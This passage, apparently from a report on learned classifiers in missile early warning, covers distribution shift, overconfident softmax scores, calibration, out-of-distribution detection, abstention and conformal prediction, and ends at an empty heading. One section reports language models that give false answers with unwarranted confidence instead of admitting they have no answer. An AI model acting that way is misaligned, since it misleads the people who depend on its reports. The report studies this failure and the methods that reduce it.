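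Designers who fear such a miss can lower the threshold on the infrared data, but this increases false reports. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a threshold of 2 missed about 16% of launches and produced about 230 false reports a day. Suppose a new weapon with a fainter plume scores only 1.5 on average instead of 3. The same threshold would miss 69% of these weapons. To bring the miss rate back to 16%, designers would have to lower the threshold to 0.5, which would raise false reports to about 3,100 a day.

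The designers also don't know how faint the unseen weapon's signal will be, so they can't calculate how far to lower the threshold. Lowering it could bring back the false alarms that a learned classifier had removed, even if the classifier works as designed.

China, for example, may feel this pressure. Richter and Tom report that an official at a research academy of China's missile force won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. But they think China wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft mainly for air defence, where a false alarm is less likely to lead to nuclear retaliation.

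### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

Hospitals provide a well-measured case of a learned warning system used in new conditions. Hundreds of American hospitals have used software that scores patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from one widely used program, the Epic Sepsis Model, as COVID-19 arrived.

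They collected scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020 and aligned the hospitals' records by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. A score of 6 or more counted as an alert, with at most one alert per patient per day. The figures below are daily totals for all 24 hospitals.

| Time relative to first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
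|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after its nurses complained that there were too many.

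Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so the extra ones may not all have been false positives. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Sending healthier patients home can raise the share of patients who trigger an alert but not the total number of alerts, so the additional 410 a day must have come from people who were newly admitted or had become sicker.

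The increase in alerts in 2020 probably did not come only from sepsis becoming more common. A more recent paper, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated a model on almost 32,000 hospital stays, 3.3% of them with sepsis. The model caught 62% of the sepsis cases and raised a false alert in 12.4% of the other stays. If those two rates stayed fixed, sepsis would have to affect nearly a third of all stays for the share with an alert to double. The comparison is rough because the studies used different thresholds and counted alerts differently, but it suggests that the inputs or their meaning changed in 2020 as well as the base rate. For instance, a viral illness may have produced readings that had previously pointed to bacterial sepsis.

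The hospitals had advantages that a nuclear warning crew would lack. With about a thousand alerts a day, staff noticed the change within weeks. They could also examine the patients, or switch the software off and go back to clinical judgement. A warning crew might not see any sign of a shift until it had to judge an alarm that could lead to retaliation.

### Current models on unfamiliar radar and infrared images

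No public test measures how missile-warning classifiers perform on data unlike their training data, but several recent studies use similar sensors. One of the most informative is *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Inkawhich took an image model trained on web pictures, trained it further on unlabelled radar images, and then adapted it to distinguish 40 types of vehicle. He changed one condition at a time between the labelled training images and the test images.

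| What changed between training and test | Accuracy, after unlabelled images from the same collection | Accuracy, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Radar frequency band | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 95.5% | 84.5% |
| Side from which the radar saw the vehicle | 66.0% | 36.6% |
| Steepness of the view | 63.8% | 44.1% |
| Background (simple to cluttered) | 47.6% | 27.1% |

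The near-perfect result under familiar conditions did not show which changes would reduce accuracy. Without these results, an engineer might have wrongly expected a new radar band to cause more trouble than a cluttered background. The model with the best results had also been given unlabelled images from the same collection, which nobody could supply for a weapon that had never flown. Missile classifiers may well lose less accuracy, because recognising a rocket plume is easier than telling 40 vehicles apart.

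Infrared detectors can miss more drones, and a larger share of their detections can be false, when footage differs from their training data. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained the same program on different public collections of infrared drone footage. When tested on one large collection, the version trained on footage from that collection missed 54% of the drones, and 3% of its detections were false. A version trained on footage from Hamburg missed 89%, and 14% of its detections were false. With the least suitable training data, 76% of detections were false.

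Two of the cameras had filmed the same flights, which makes comparing them fairer. On images from one camera, a detector trained on the other camera's images scored 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 for a detector trained on images from the same camera. When the cameras' roles were reversed, the scores were 0.61 and 0.63. In another sequence, the picture's contrast changed abruptly, probably because the camera had adjusted it automatically, and a detector lost a drone that was still plainly visible. These results matter for replacing a satellite, because a new sensor may process its images differently even when it watches the same missile fields.

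Accuracy sometimes falls less sharply. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three classifiers to label scenes in aerial photographs. Accuracy was about 97% to 99% on new photographs from the training collection and 84% to 93% on two other collections with equivalent labels. Developers who test on only one collection would miss this drop. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) criticises single-collection testing in research on infrared detectors.

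### What retraining, simulation and larger models can cover

Developers can retrain a classifier as arsenals change, as Northrop Grumman plans to do with the Space Force's false-track filter. This works for weapons that other states test in view of the satellites, but there are no recorded launches of a new type to train on before its first flight. Even after a few flights, there is little evidence of how reliably the classifier recognises the new type. If it recognises all five recorded launches of a new missile, its true miss rate for that missile could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

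Knowing when to retrain a classifier can also be hard. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built a monitor to detect gradual changes in the data a robot receives. After each new episode, such as one aircraft taxiing to a runway, a program compares the new data with some older data and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, it can only be right half the time. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by about 1.46 after each correct prediction and by about 0.54 after each wrong one, and raises an alert when the score reaches 100. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alert to 1%.

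Even if the program guesses right every time, the score needs 13 episodes to pass 100. That is fast enough for an ageing sensor or a change of season. But an attack may be a single episode, and Luo and colleagues say their method isn't meant for sudden rare events. Recognising one unfamiliar input requires other methods.

Engineers understand the physics of hot exhaust and reflected sunlight well enough to simulate a known missile from every angle and in every season, without waiting for a launch. For an unknown missile, they have to guess the fuel, burn time and flight path. They can train the classifier on a wide range of guesses, but the wider the range, the more harmless objects will match it.

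Simulated images also differ from real ones in ways that may affect a classifier's accuracy. Inkawhich trained models on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles and tested them on real images. The model that did best across all his tasks classified 79% of the images correctly, and the highest score by any model was 89%. Several models scored 99% or more on the same ten vehicles when both the training and test images were real.

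Testing a model on data from the same simulator it was trained on will not reveal this gap. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025), for example, uses 80% of its simulated flight data for training and the remaining 20% for testing.

For radar, the evidence is mixed on whether large pretrained models will adapt better. Many people hope they will, because they are trained on far more data than any missile archive contains. When Inkawhich used models as they were, adding only a simple method for comparing images, a web-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters averaged 34% across ten tasks. A model about one-eightieth of its size, which had trained further on roughly 180,000 radar images, averaged 80%. Fine-tuning raised a small web-trained model to 72%. General training is therefore useful, but it didn't make up for the missing radar data.

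*SARATR-X-v2* (2026) describes a pretrained radar model tested on twelve benchmarks, but acknowledges that the evidence doesn't yet show that the model is robust to different sensors, resolutions and geometric distortion.

Pretraining on satellite images may not make models more stable either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on images degraded by simulated cloud and other effects. All of them performed worse, and those pretrained on satellite or aerial images were no more robust than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The best model on clean images was often not the best on degraded ones. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, and the models remained overconfident.

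More varied data seems to help more than a larger model. Lenhard and colleagues found that a detector's score depended far more on its training data than on its size or design. On the Hamburg footage, a detector trained on the most varied collection scored 0.73, while the one trained on the Hamburg footage itself scored 0.69. The equivalent for missile warning would be an archive covering many sensors, seasons and countries, which few states have and none is likely to share.

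### Written rules also fail on new events

A classifier's errors in an unfamiliar situation should be compared with what a written rule would have done in the same situation. The false Soviet alarm of 1983 had passed the prescribed checks, as bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* points out, and the officer on duty was supposed to report it. A written rule that every rocket rising from the open sea is a submarine's missile would misjudge a satellite launch from a barge just as badly as a classifier that had learned the same rule.

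In *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hand-written filters and learned detectors on small infrared targets from collections that the learned detectors had not trained on. In one collection, the filters found 62% to 82% of the targets, with 54 to 625 false alarms per million pixels. The learned detectors found 79% to 90%, with 37 to 163 false alarms per million pixels.

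The learned detectors' advantage was smaller when they had trained on only one other collection. In one test, a hand-written filter found 78.4% of the targets, slightly more than any learned detector, but it also raised more false alarms. Hand-written methods are insensitive to distribution shift, as Fu and colleagues describe them, in the sense that they have no training data for new scenes to differ from. But their error rates still vary with the scene. The oldest filter, for example, raised about eight times as many false alarms in one collection as in another.

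A learned classifier may make fewer errors than a written rule even on unfamiliar data, at least if its training data were varied. The main argument for written rules is that developers can scrutinise them more fully than learned behaviour, as Avin and Amadae (2019) observe in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*. For example, an engineer reading a rule about launches at sea could ask what would happen if a company launched satellites from a ship.

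Listing a system's assumptions does not ensure that anyone will question the one that turns out to be false. The Soviet designers had planned for sunlight, but it still caused their satellites to give a false warning.

Developers of learned classifiers can find some gaps in their training data by documenting it, as Lenhard and colleagues recommend for infrared footage. If the record lists every launch site, sensor and missile type, an engineer can see, for example, that the data include no satellite launches from the sea. Accidental patterns are harder to list. Some of the drone footage had text, such as the time, printed on the picture, and one detector reported stray characters as drones.

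## Classifiers that are confident and wrong

The image models that Lehmann and colleagues tested remained overconfident under heavy simulated cloud, when most of their answers were wrong. Such errors are harder to catch than low-scoring ones. A crew could rely on high scores and double-check only the low ones if the score fell whenever the classifier was likely to be wrong. The Pentagon's 2026 request for threat-identification software asks for a confidence score with each alert, so it matters whether that score reflects the chance of error.

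### How scores become percentages

A neural network that sorts events into several classes first calculates a raw score for each class, which can be any number. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into percentages. If z_k is the raw score for class k and there are K classes, the percentage for class k is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose a network gives an event raw scores of 4 for "missile", 1 for "satellite launcher" and 0 for "reflected sunlight". The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Engineers usually call the highest percentage the network's confidence.

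Softmax turns any three numbers into percentages that add up to 100%, so that total isn't evidence that these percentages are accurate probabilities. If another network's raw scores were always twice as large, this event would get 8, 2 and 0, and the percentage for "missile" would be 99.7%. The two networks would give the same verdict on every event, so they would score the same on a test of accuracy, even though the first leaves about 6% for the alternatives and the second leaves 0.3%.

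Training tends to push the raw scores apart. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, the training program can still reduce the loss by raising the highest scores. For example, raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.01 without changing the classification.

Softmax also assigns no probability to objects outside the classifier's categories. If the sensor picks up a falling rocket body, the formula still divides the full 100% among missile, satellite launcher and sunlight.

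### Checking the percentages against outcomes

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1

Here Ŷ is the class the network predicted, Y is the true class and P̂ is the confidence. For example, 80% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

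No test set has enough cases to check every value of p, so researchers group verdicts with similar confidence. Suppose a classifier has labeled 200 objects as missiles, and people have since found out what each one was.

| Average confidence | Alarms | Real missiles | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 28 | 56% | 4 points |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 99% | 100 | 90 | 90% | 9 points |

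The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of alarms in each group: 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 8 percentage points. This average hides the most serious problem, which is that ten in 100 alarms in the top group were false, when the scores implied only one.

A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. At the Space Force's ratio of 1,200 false tracks per missile, a program that gave every track a 0.08% chance of being a missile would be almost perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell missiles from false tracks. Researchers often also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It penalises both misplaced confidence and uninformative answers. However, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) notes that the Brier score is insensitive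 to the probabilities given to very rare events, which matter most in warning.

High confidence also takes a lot of data to verify. By the zero-failure bound, engineers would need about 3,000 alarms scored at 99.9%, all of them correct, to show that no more than one in 1,000 such alarms is false.

### Why networks become overconfident

Guo and colleagues compared a small network with a 1990s design to a much deeper modern one on photographs of 100 kinds of object. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its confidence was far too high, with a calibration error of 16.5 percentage points. During part of the training of a variant of the modern network, the error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse, so developers who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement.

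Temperature scaling was the remedy that worked best in most of their tests. Engineers divide all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax, and choose the temperature that best fits labelled examples kept out of training. With a temperature of 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "missile" falls from 93.6% to 73.6%. Temperature scaling reduced the deep network's calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 points.

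Temperature scaling never changes which class gets the highest probability. In a classifier with two classes, it doesn't change the ranking of events either, so it can't separate missiles from false tracks any better. It corrects the confidence reported with an alarm, which is useful only if somebody uses that confidence to make a decision.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of neural network can become more confident as inputs get farther from its training data. These networks use ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. They divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. An input that moves away from the data in a straight line eventually stays in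 one region, where the gap between the top two scores keeps growing with distance.

In a two-class network, if one class's score leads the other's by 0.5, the confidence is 62%. If the lead grows in proportion to distance, an input ten times as far away gets 99.3%, and one twenty times as far away gets 99.995%. The invented gas flare that scored 0.99998 as a missile is a simple example, because it burned for far longer than a rocket would. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because with a temperature of 2, an input still reaches the same confidence at twice the distance.

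The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel brightness is limited. Hein and colleagues also found a partial remedy: include random noise in the training and teach the network to give every category the same percentage when shown noise. This lowered confidence on unrelated images too, with about the same accuracy on the original task. Noise is easy to generate, but a new missile may look much more like the old ones than noise does, so the remedy may not lower confidence on it.

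Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers between these extremes, on data that gradually became less familiar. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to photographs at five levels of severity, and also used text and records of clicks on advertisements. Calibration got worse with every method as the shift increased. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but much less well under strong shift, and on the advertising data it was worse than no correction. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, performed best in most tests. About five networks gave most of the benefit, while doubling the size of a single network did not help under medium or strong shift.

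### Newer image models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer image models are underconfident on familiar photographs, meaning that they are right more often than their scores suggest. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older model (86% against 82%) but had a larger calibration error (9.4 points against 3.8). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 1.6 points.

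When Hekler and colleagues distorted the photographs, the newer models became less accurate but better calibrated, because their confidence had been too low and their accuracy fell towards it. Recalibrating the models on familiar photographs removed this underconfidence. Under the most severe distortion, recalibration by temperature scaling raised one model's calibration error by 3.4 points. Engineers who recalibrate a missile classifier on peacetime clutter could make the same mistake, because every test on peacetime data would show an improvement.

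For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or photographs from a different region. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of adapted models were best overall. Earlier research cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly found that larger models and more pretraining data tended to improve calibration on unfamiliar inputs.

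Roschewitz and colleagues also found that improving calibration under shift often made calibration worse on familiar data. In a warning system, the familiar data are the everyday tracks on which engineers can measure performance, and the shifted data might come from a war. A developer judged on everyday performance would have a reason to favor calibration on everyday tracks, even though calibration in a war matters more.

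It is hard to know how far these results extend to infrared satellites. Hekler and colleagues found that the pattern from web photographs did not carry over to four collections of medical images, where an older family of designs was consistently better calibrated. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) presents a new method that cut calibration error by 40% on a collection of tissue images, but still describes calibration under unforeseen shifts as a significant challenge.

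### Language models that guess

A language model that summarises intelligence for a command centre can be overconfident in a different way, by giving a false answer instead of reporting that it has none. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it left unanswered.

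Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%, but Carbon also gave more wrong answers. The figures work out to about five wrong answers per 100 questions for Carbon and two for Argon.

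The rates change quickly and do not always improve. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. By November, it had risen to 59% for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Answering trivia is different from summarising reports, but an armed force would have to measure the rate again each time it upgraded its model.

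A language model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable, and asked for a confidence estimate each time. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than they would have got by guessing at random and reporting suitably low confidence. Small models can be even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which they reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

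There is some reason to hope that calibration can be improved. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's internal calculations contain a well-calibrated signal of whether its answer is correct, but its stated confidence is almost unrelated to this signal. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training left a model mostly uncertain when it was wrong, whereas it had been confident before.

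### A score of 99% in a warning chain

Suppose a filter keeps tracks that score above 0.5, software alerts an operator above 0.9, and a command centre gets an automatic message above 0.95. If all three checks use the same score, a false track that scores 0.99 passes all of them, and the later checks add no protection against it.

A high score can also stop the system from gathering more evidence. If software requests extra radar time only for doubtful tracks, say those scored between 0.2 and 0.95, it never rechecks its confident errors. Very low scores cause the same problem. If tracks with a score of 0.01 are missiles 3% of the time, a filter that drops them discards three times as many missiles as its designers expect.

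An overconfident score can also outweigh contrary evidence from another sensor. Suppose an infrared classifier gives a track 0.99 and a radar classifier gives it 0.1. With independent errors and equal numbers of missiles and false tracks, as before, a fusion model multiplies odds of 99 to 1 by odds of 1 to 9 and gets 11 to 1, or a score of 0.92. But if the infrared classifier is the one in the table, only 90% of the tracks it scores at 0.99 are missiles. The infrared odds should then be 9 to 1, and the correct combined score is 0.5. If the infrared score had been 0.999, the fused score would have been 0.99 despite the radar's 0.1.

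The error can reverse a decision. Suppose an air-defence commander thinks shooting at a harmless aircraft is 20 times as bad as letting a missile through. By the cost formula, the commander should fire if the probability of a missile is above 20/21, or about 95%. If each missed missile counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm over 100 alarms scored at 0.99 is as follows.

| | If 99 of 100 alarms are real | If 90 of 100 alarms are real |
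|---|---|---|
| Fire at every alarm | 1 × 20 = 20 | 10 × 20 = 200 |
| Hold fire every time | 99 × 1 = 99 | 90 × 1 = 90 |

A commander who takes the score literally will fire, expecting 20 units of harm, and cause 200. Holding fire and looking for more evidence would have been better. The classifier chose "missile" in both columns and was usually right, so the extra harm comes entirely from the overstated percentage.

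### Confidence labels in older systems

Even without machine learning, warning systems have reported false alarms with high confidence, using rules that engineers wrote. Soviet software gave the false alarm of 1983 its highest reliability rating, and in October 1979 an American radar reported a falling rocket body as a missile "with high confidence".

One advantage of a learned score over such labels is that engineers can compare it with thousands of routine tracks and correct it, as in the table of 200 alarms. A label such as "high" doesn't give a frequency to check. For everyday clutter, a recalibrated classifier could therefore give crews a better idea of how far to trust an alarm than the old systems did.

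A percentage can mislead because it looks like a measured frequency even when nobody has measured it, and other software can use it directly in a calculation. Petrov distrusted the 1983 rating because it seemed too high, but a fusion model would have multiplied it into its estimate anyway.

### What recalibration can't cover

Engineers can recalibrate each network in an ensemble and then average the results, which Roschewitz and colleagues found works better under distribution shift than averaging first. They can also show the crew how much the networks' scores differ. If five networks score a track at 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30, the average is 0.76, but the spread shows that the classification depends on chance differences in how the networks were trained. Similar scores are less informative, because all five networks may have been trained on the same incomplete archive.

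Software could also report an interval based on past results. For the top group in the table, it could display "90 of 100 earlier alarms with this score were real", with a 95% interval of roughly 83% to 94%. The air-defence commander would then see that even the upper end of the interval is below the 95% needed to fire.

All of these methods depend on labelled cases that resemble the new one. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the examples used for recalibration come from the same distribution as the data the classifier will process. A missile that has never flown has no earlier alarms to count, and an interval based on no cases runs from 0% to 100%. Every past warning of nuclear attack was false, so a program calibrated on that record alone would give any new warning a zero probability of being true, including a warning of a real attack.

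An interval from 0% to 100% would at least be accurate, but the software will display it only if something has recognised the event as new. Otherwise it will apply the record for ordinary tracks with the same score, even though that record doesn't describe the event.

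## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to classify them

A classifier trained to sort tracks into missiles and everything else will put any track into one of those two groups, however unfamiliar it is. In a method researchers call abstention, engineers can add a third output, "not recognised", and pass tracks with that label to a person or another sensor.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to abstain. A track may be ambiguous, for instance because it fits a faint missile and a drifting glint about equally well. Or it may be novel, meaning that little in the training data resembles it. An ambiguous track usually gets a middling score, but a classifier can be very confident about a novel one. Out-of-distribution detection aims to recognise novel inputs.

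### Four kinds of detector

Each kind of detector calculates a number for an input, and software flags the input if the number crosses a threshold.

| Detector | Input | Score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The classifier's percentages for the known classes | The highest percentage (low means unfamiliar) | A new object gets a high percentage because it shares a feature that separates the known classes |
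| Distance | Features the network has calculated from the data | Distance to the average of the nearest class | The network never learned the features that set the new object apart |
| Density | The sensor data or the features | How probable such an input is under a model of the training data | The new object produces readings that are also common in the training data |
| Ensemble | The outputs of several separately trained networks | How much the networks disagree | All the networks agree on the same wrong class |

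Confidence is the easiest score to get, because the classifier already produces it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image models with several such scores. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar photographs passed, but on average more than 60% of unfamiliar photographs passed too. Confidence scores also tended to flag familiar photographs as unfamiliar when they showed several known objects, because more than one label was right.

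Distance detectors usually measure how far the input's features are from each class's average, in units of how much that feature normally varies. For a feature vector f, a class average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together, the squared distance is

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Suppose a track differs from the average missile by 6 kilometres in altitude, which has a standard deviation of 2 kilometres, and by 6 seconds in burn time, which has a standard deviation of 10 seconds. If the two features vary independently, the squared distance is 3² + 0.6² = 9.36, and altitude contributes 9 of that.

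A distance score can flag a new object only if the network has learned a feature in which that object is unusual. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The distance score was barely better than chance at flagging the dogs because the network represented them almost exactly as it represented cats. A network that had learned to separate missiles from ordinary cloud by brightness might similarly have classified the mirror-like reflections of 1983 as missiles.

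Density models learn how often each kind of input occurs, so they can be used to flag rare inputs as unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports good results from one such model in detecting radar targets. But low density is an imperfect sign that an input is unfamiliar. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar readings one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives readings of −1 and 1 the same density, although the unfamiliar source produces readings near 1 about 55 times as often as near −1. Li and colleagues also found that making a density model fit familiar photographs less well could steadily improve its detection of unfamiliar ones.

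For ensembles, a common score measures disagreement as the uncertainty of the networks' average answer minus the average uncertainty of their separate answers. The five networks in the earlier example, which scored one track between 0.30 and 0.99, disagree by about 0.32 bits. If all five had given the track 0.76, the disagreement would have been zero. Li and colleagues found that giving a related kind of model additional familiar examples reduced the uncertainty about its weights but made it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

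Engineers can also write a simple check by hand, such as one that flags any track that lasts longer than every track in the training data. This check would probably have caught the invented gas flare, which burned for ten minutes.

### When to abstain

A detector needs a rule for when to abstain. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for ambiguous cases, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. As before, reporting a missile has an expected loss of (1 − P) × C_FP, and dismissing the track has an expected loss of P × C_FN. Abstaining is a third option, with a loss of C_A.

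If either kind of error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, a classifier should abstain when P, the probability of the positive class (here, an attack), is between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, so the classifier gives a verdict only if P is below 0.2 or above 0.8. If c is greater than 0.5, the classifier should never abstain, because even guessing at random has an expected loss of only 0.5.

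Chow's rule treats the score as an accurate probability, so an overconfident classifier abstains too rarely. The ten invented tracks below show what the rule catches and misses. The last column adds a distance detector that flags any track more than 3 standard deviations from the nearest class.

| Track | Missile score | Distance | What it was | Forced choice at 0.5 | Chow's rule, c = 0.2 | Chow's rule and distance |
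|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.8 | Missile | Missile | Missile | Missile |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.2 | Missile | Missile | Missile | Missile |
| 3 | 0.92 | 3.2 | Missile seen from a rare angle | Missile | Missile | Abstain |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.9 | Glint | Missile (wrong) | Abstain | Abstain |
| 5 | 0.55 | 2.1 | Missile | Missile | Abstain | Abstain |
| 6 | 0.35 | 1.7 | Missile | Not a missile (wrong) | Abstain | Abstain |
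| 7 | 0.15 | 1.4 | Gas flare | Not a missile | Not a missile | Not a missile |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.9 | Glint | Not a missile | Not a missile | Not a missile |
| 9 | 0.03 | 1.1 | Cloud | Not a missile | Not a missile | Not a missile |
| 10 | 0.01 | 4.1 | Missile of a new type | Not a missile (wrong) | Not a missile (wrong) | Abstain |

When the classifier must label every track, it gets three wrong. Chow's rule avoids two of those errors by abstaining on three tracks, but the classifier still labels the new missile harmless with high confidence. The distance detector flags the new missile, but also flags an ordinary one seen from a rare angle. With both methods, the classifier makes no errors, but a person has to examine half the tracks.

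### Risk and coverage

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses two numbers to describe a classifier that can decline to give a verdict. Coverage is the share of inputs that get a verdict, and selective risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. Developers can plot risk against coverage for every possible confidence threshold and use the curve to choose how many inputs to leave to people.

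Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on a network that classified about 93.5% of small photographs correctly. When they asked for an error rate of at most 1%, the method set a threshold at which the network classified 79% of new photographs and got 0.9% of those wrong. On a harder collection, where an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five, the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with almost 60% of photographs classified. Each guarantee held with 99.9% probability, assuming that new photographs came from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold.

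The ten tracks break that assumption, and their curve has a different shape. Confidence here means the score for whichever class the classifier chose.

| Confidence required for a verdict | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 30% |
| 80% | 70% | 14% |
| 97% | 40% | 25% |
| 99% | 20% | 50% |

Stricter thresholds reduce the risk at first by removing ambiguous tracks. Tightening the threshold further removes correct verdicts but keeps the confident error on the new missile. An engineer who had seen only the curve for familiar tracks would expect the strictest setting to be the safest.

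### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction determines how many labels a classifier should keep as possible answers. The classifier outputs a set of labels, rather than just one, that should contain the correct label in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the standard procedure.

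Engineers give each of n labelled tracks kept out of training a mismatch score, for example 1 minus the classifier's score for the correct label. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and, for an allowed error rate α, take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 tracks and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th smallest. The set for a new track contains every label whose mismatch score is at most this value.

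Suppose the 90th value is 0.72, so a label needs a score of at least 0.28 to be included. Tracks 4, 5 and 6 in the example get both labels, so the software in effect abstains on them. The other seven get one label each. Nine of the ten sets contain the right answer. Track 10 is a missile, but the software lists only "not a missile".

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 99 old tracks and the new one is equally likely. The new track's mismatch is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however bad the classifier is, although a bad one will often list both labels.

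Tracks from a new kind of attack are not exchangeable with peacetime tracks. If all ten tracks had been missiles of the new type, all ten sets could have been wrong. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that many shifts that occur in practice, over time and between environments, violate exchangeability.

Even without any shift, the guarantee is an average over all tracks. With 1,200 false tracks for every missile, the sets could include the correct label for 99.9% of tracks but omit it for every missile. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the rate for each input except by listing every label every time.

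Engineers can get a separate guarantee for missiles by setting the threshold using only recordings of missiles. For a 99% guarantee, they need at least 99 recordings. With fewer, the formula puts no limit on the mismatch, so every set of labels includes "missile". There are no recordings of nuclear attacks, so the same procedure would include "attack" in every answer.

### What detectors can't promise

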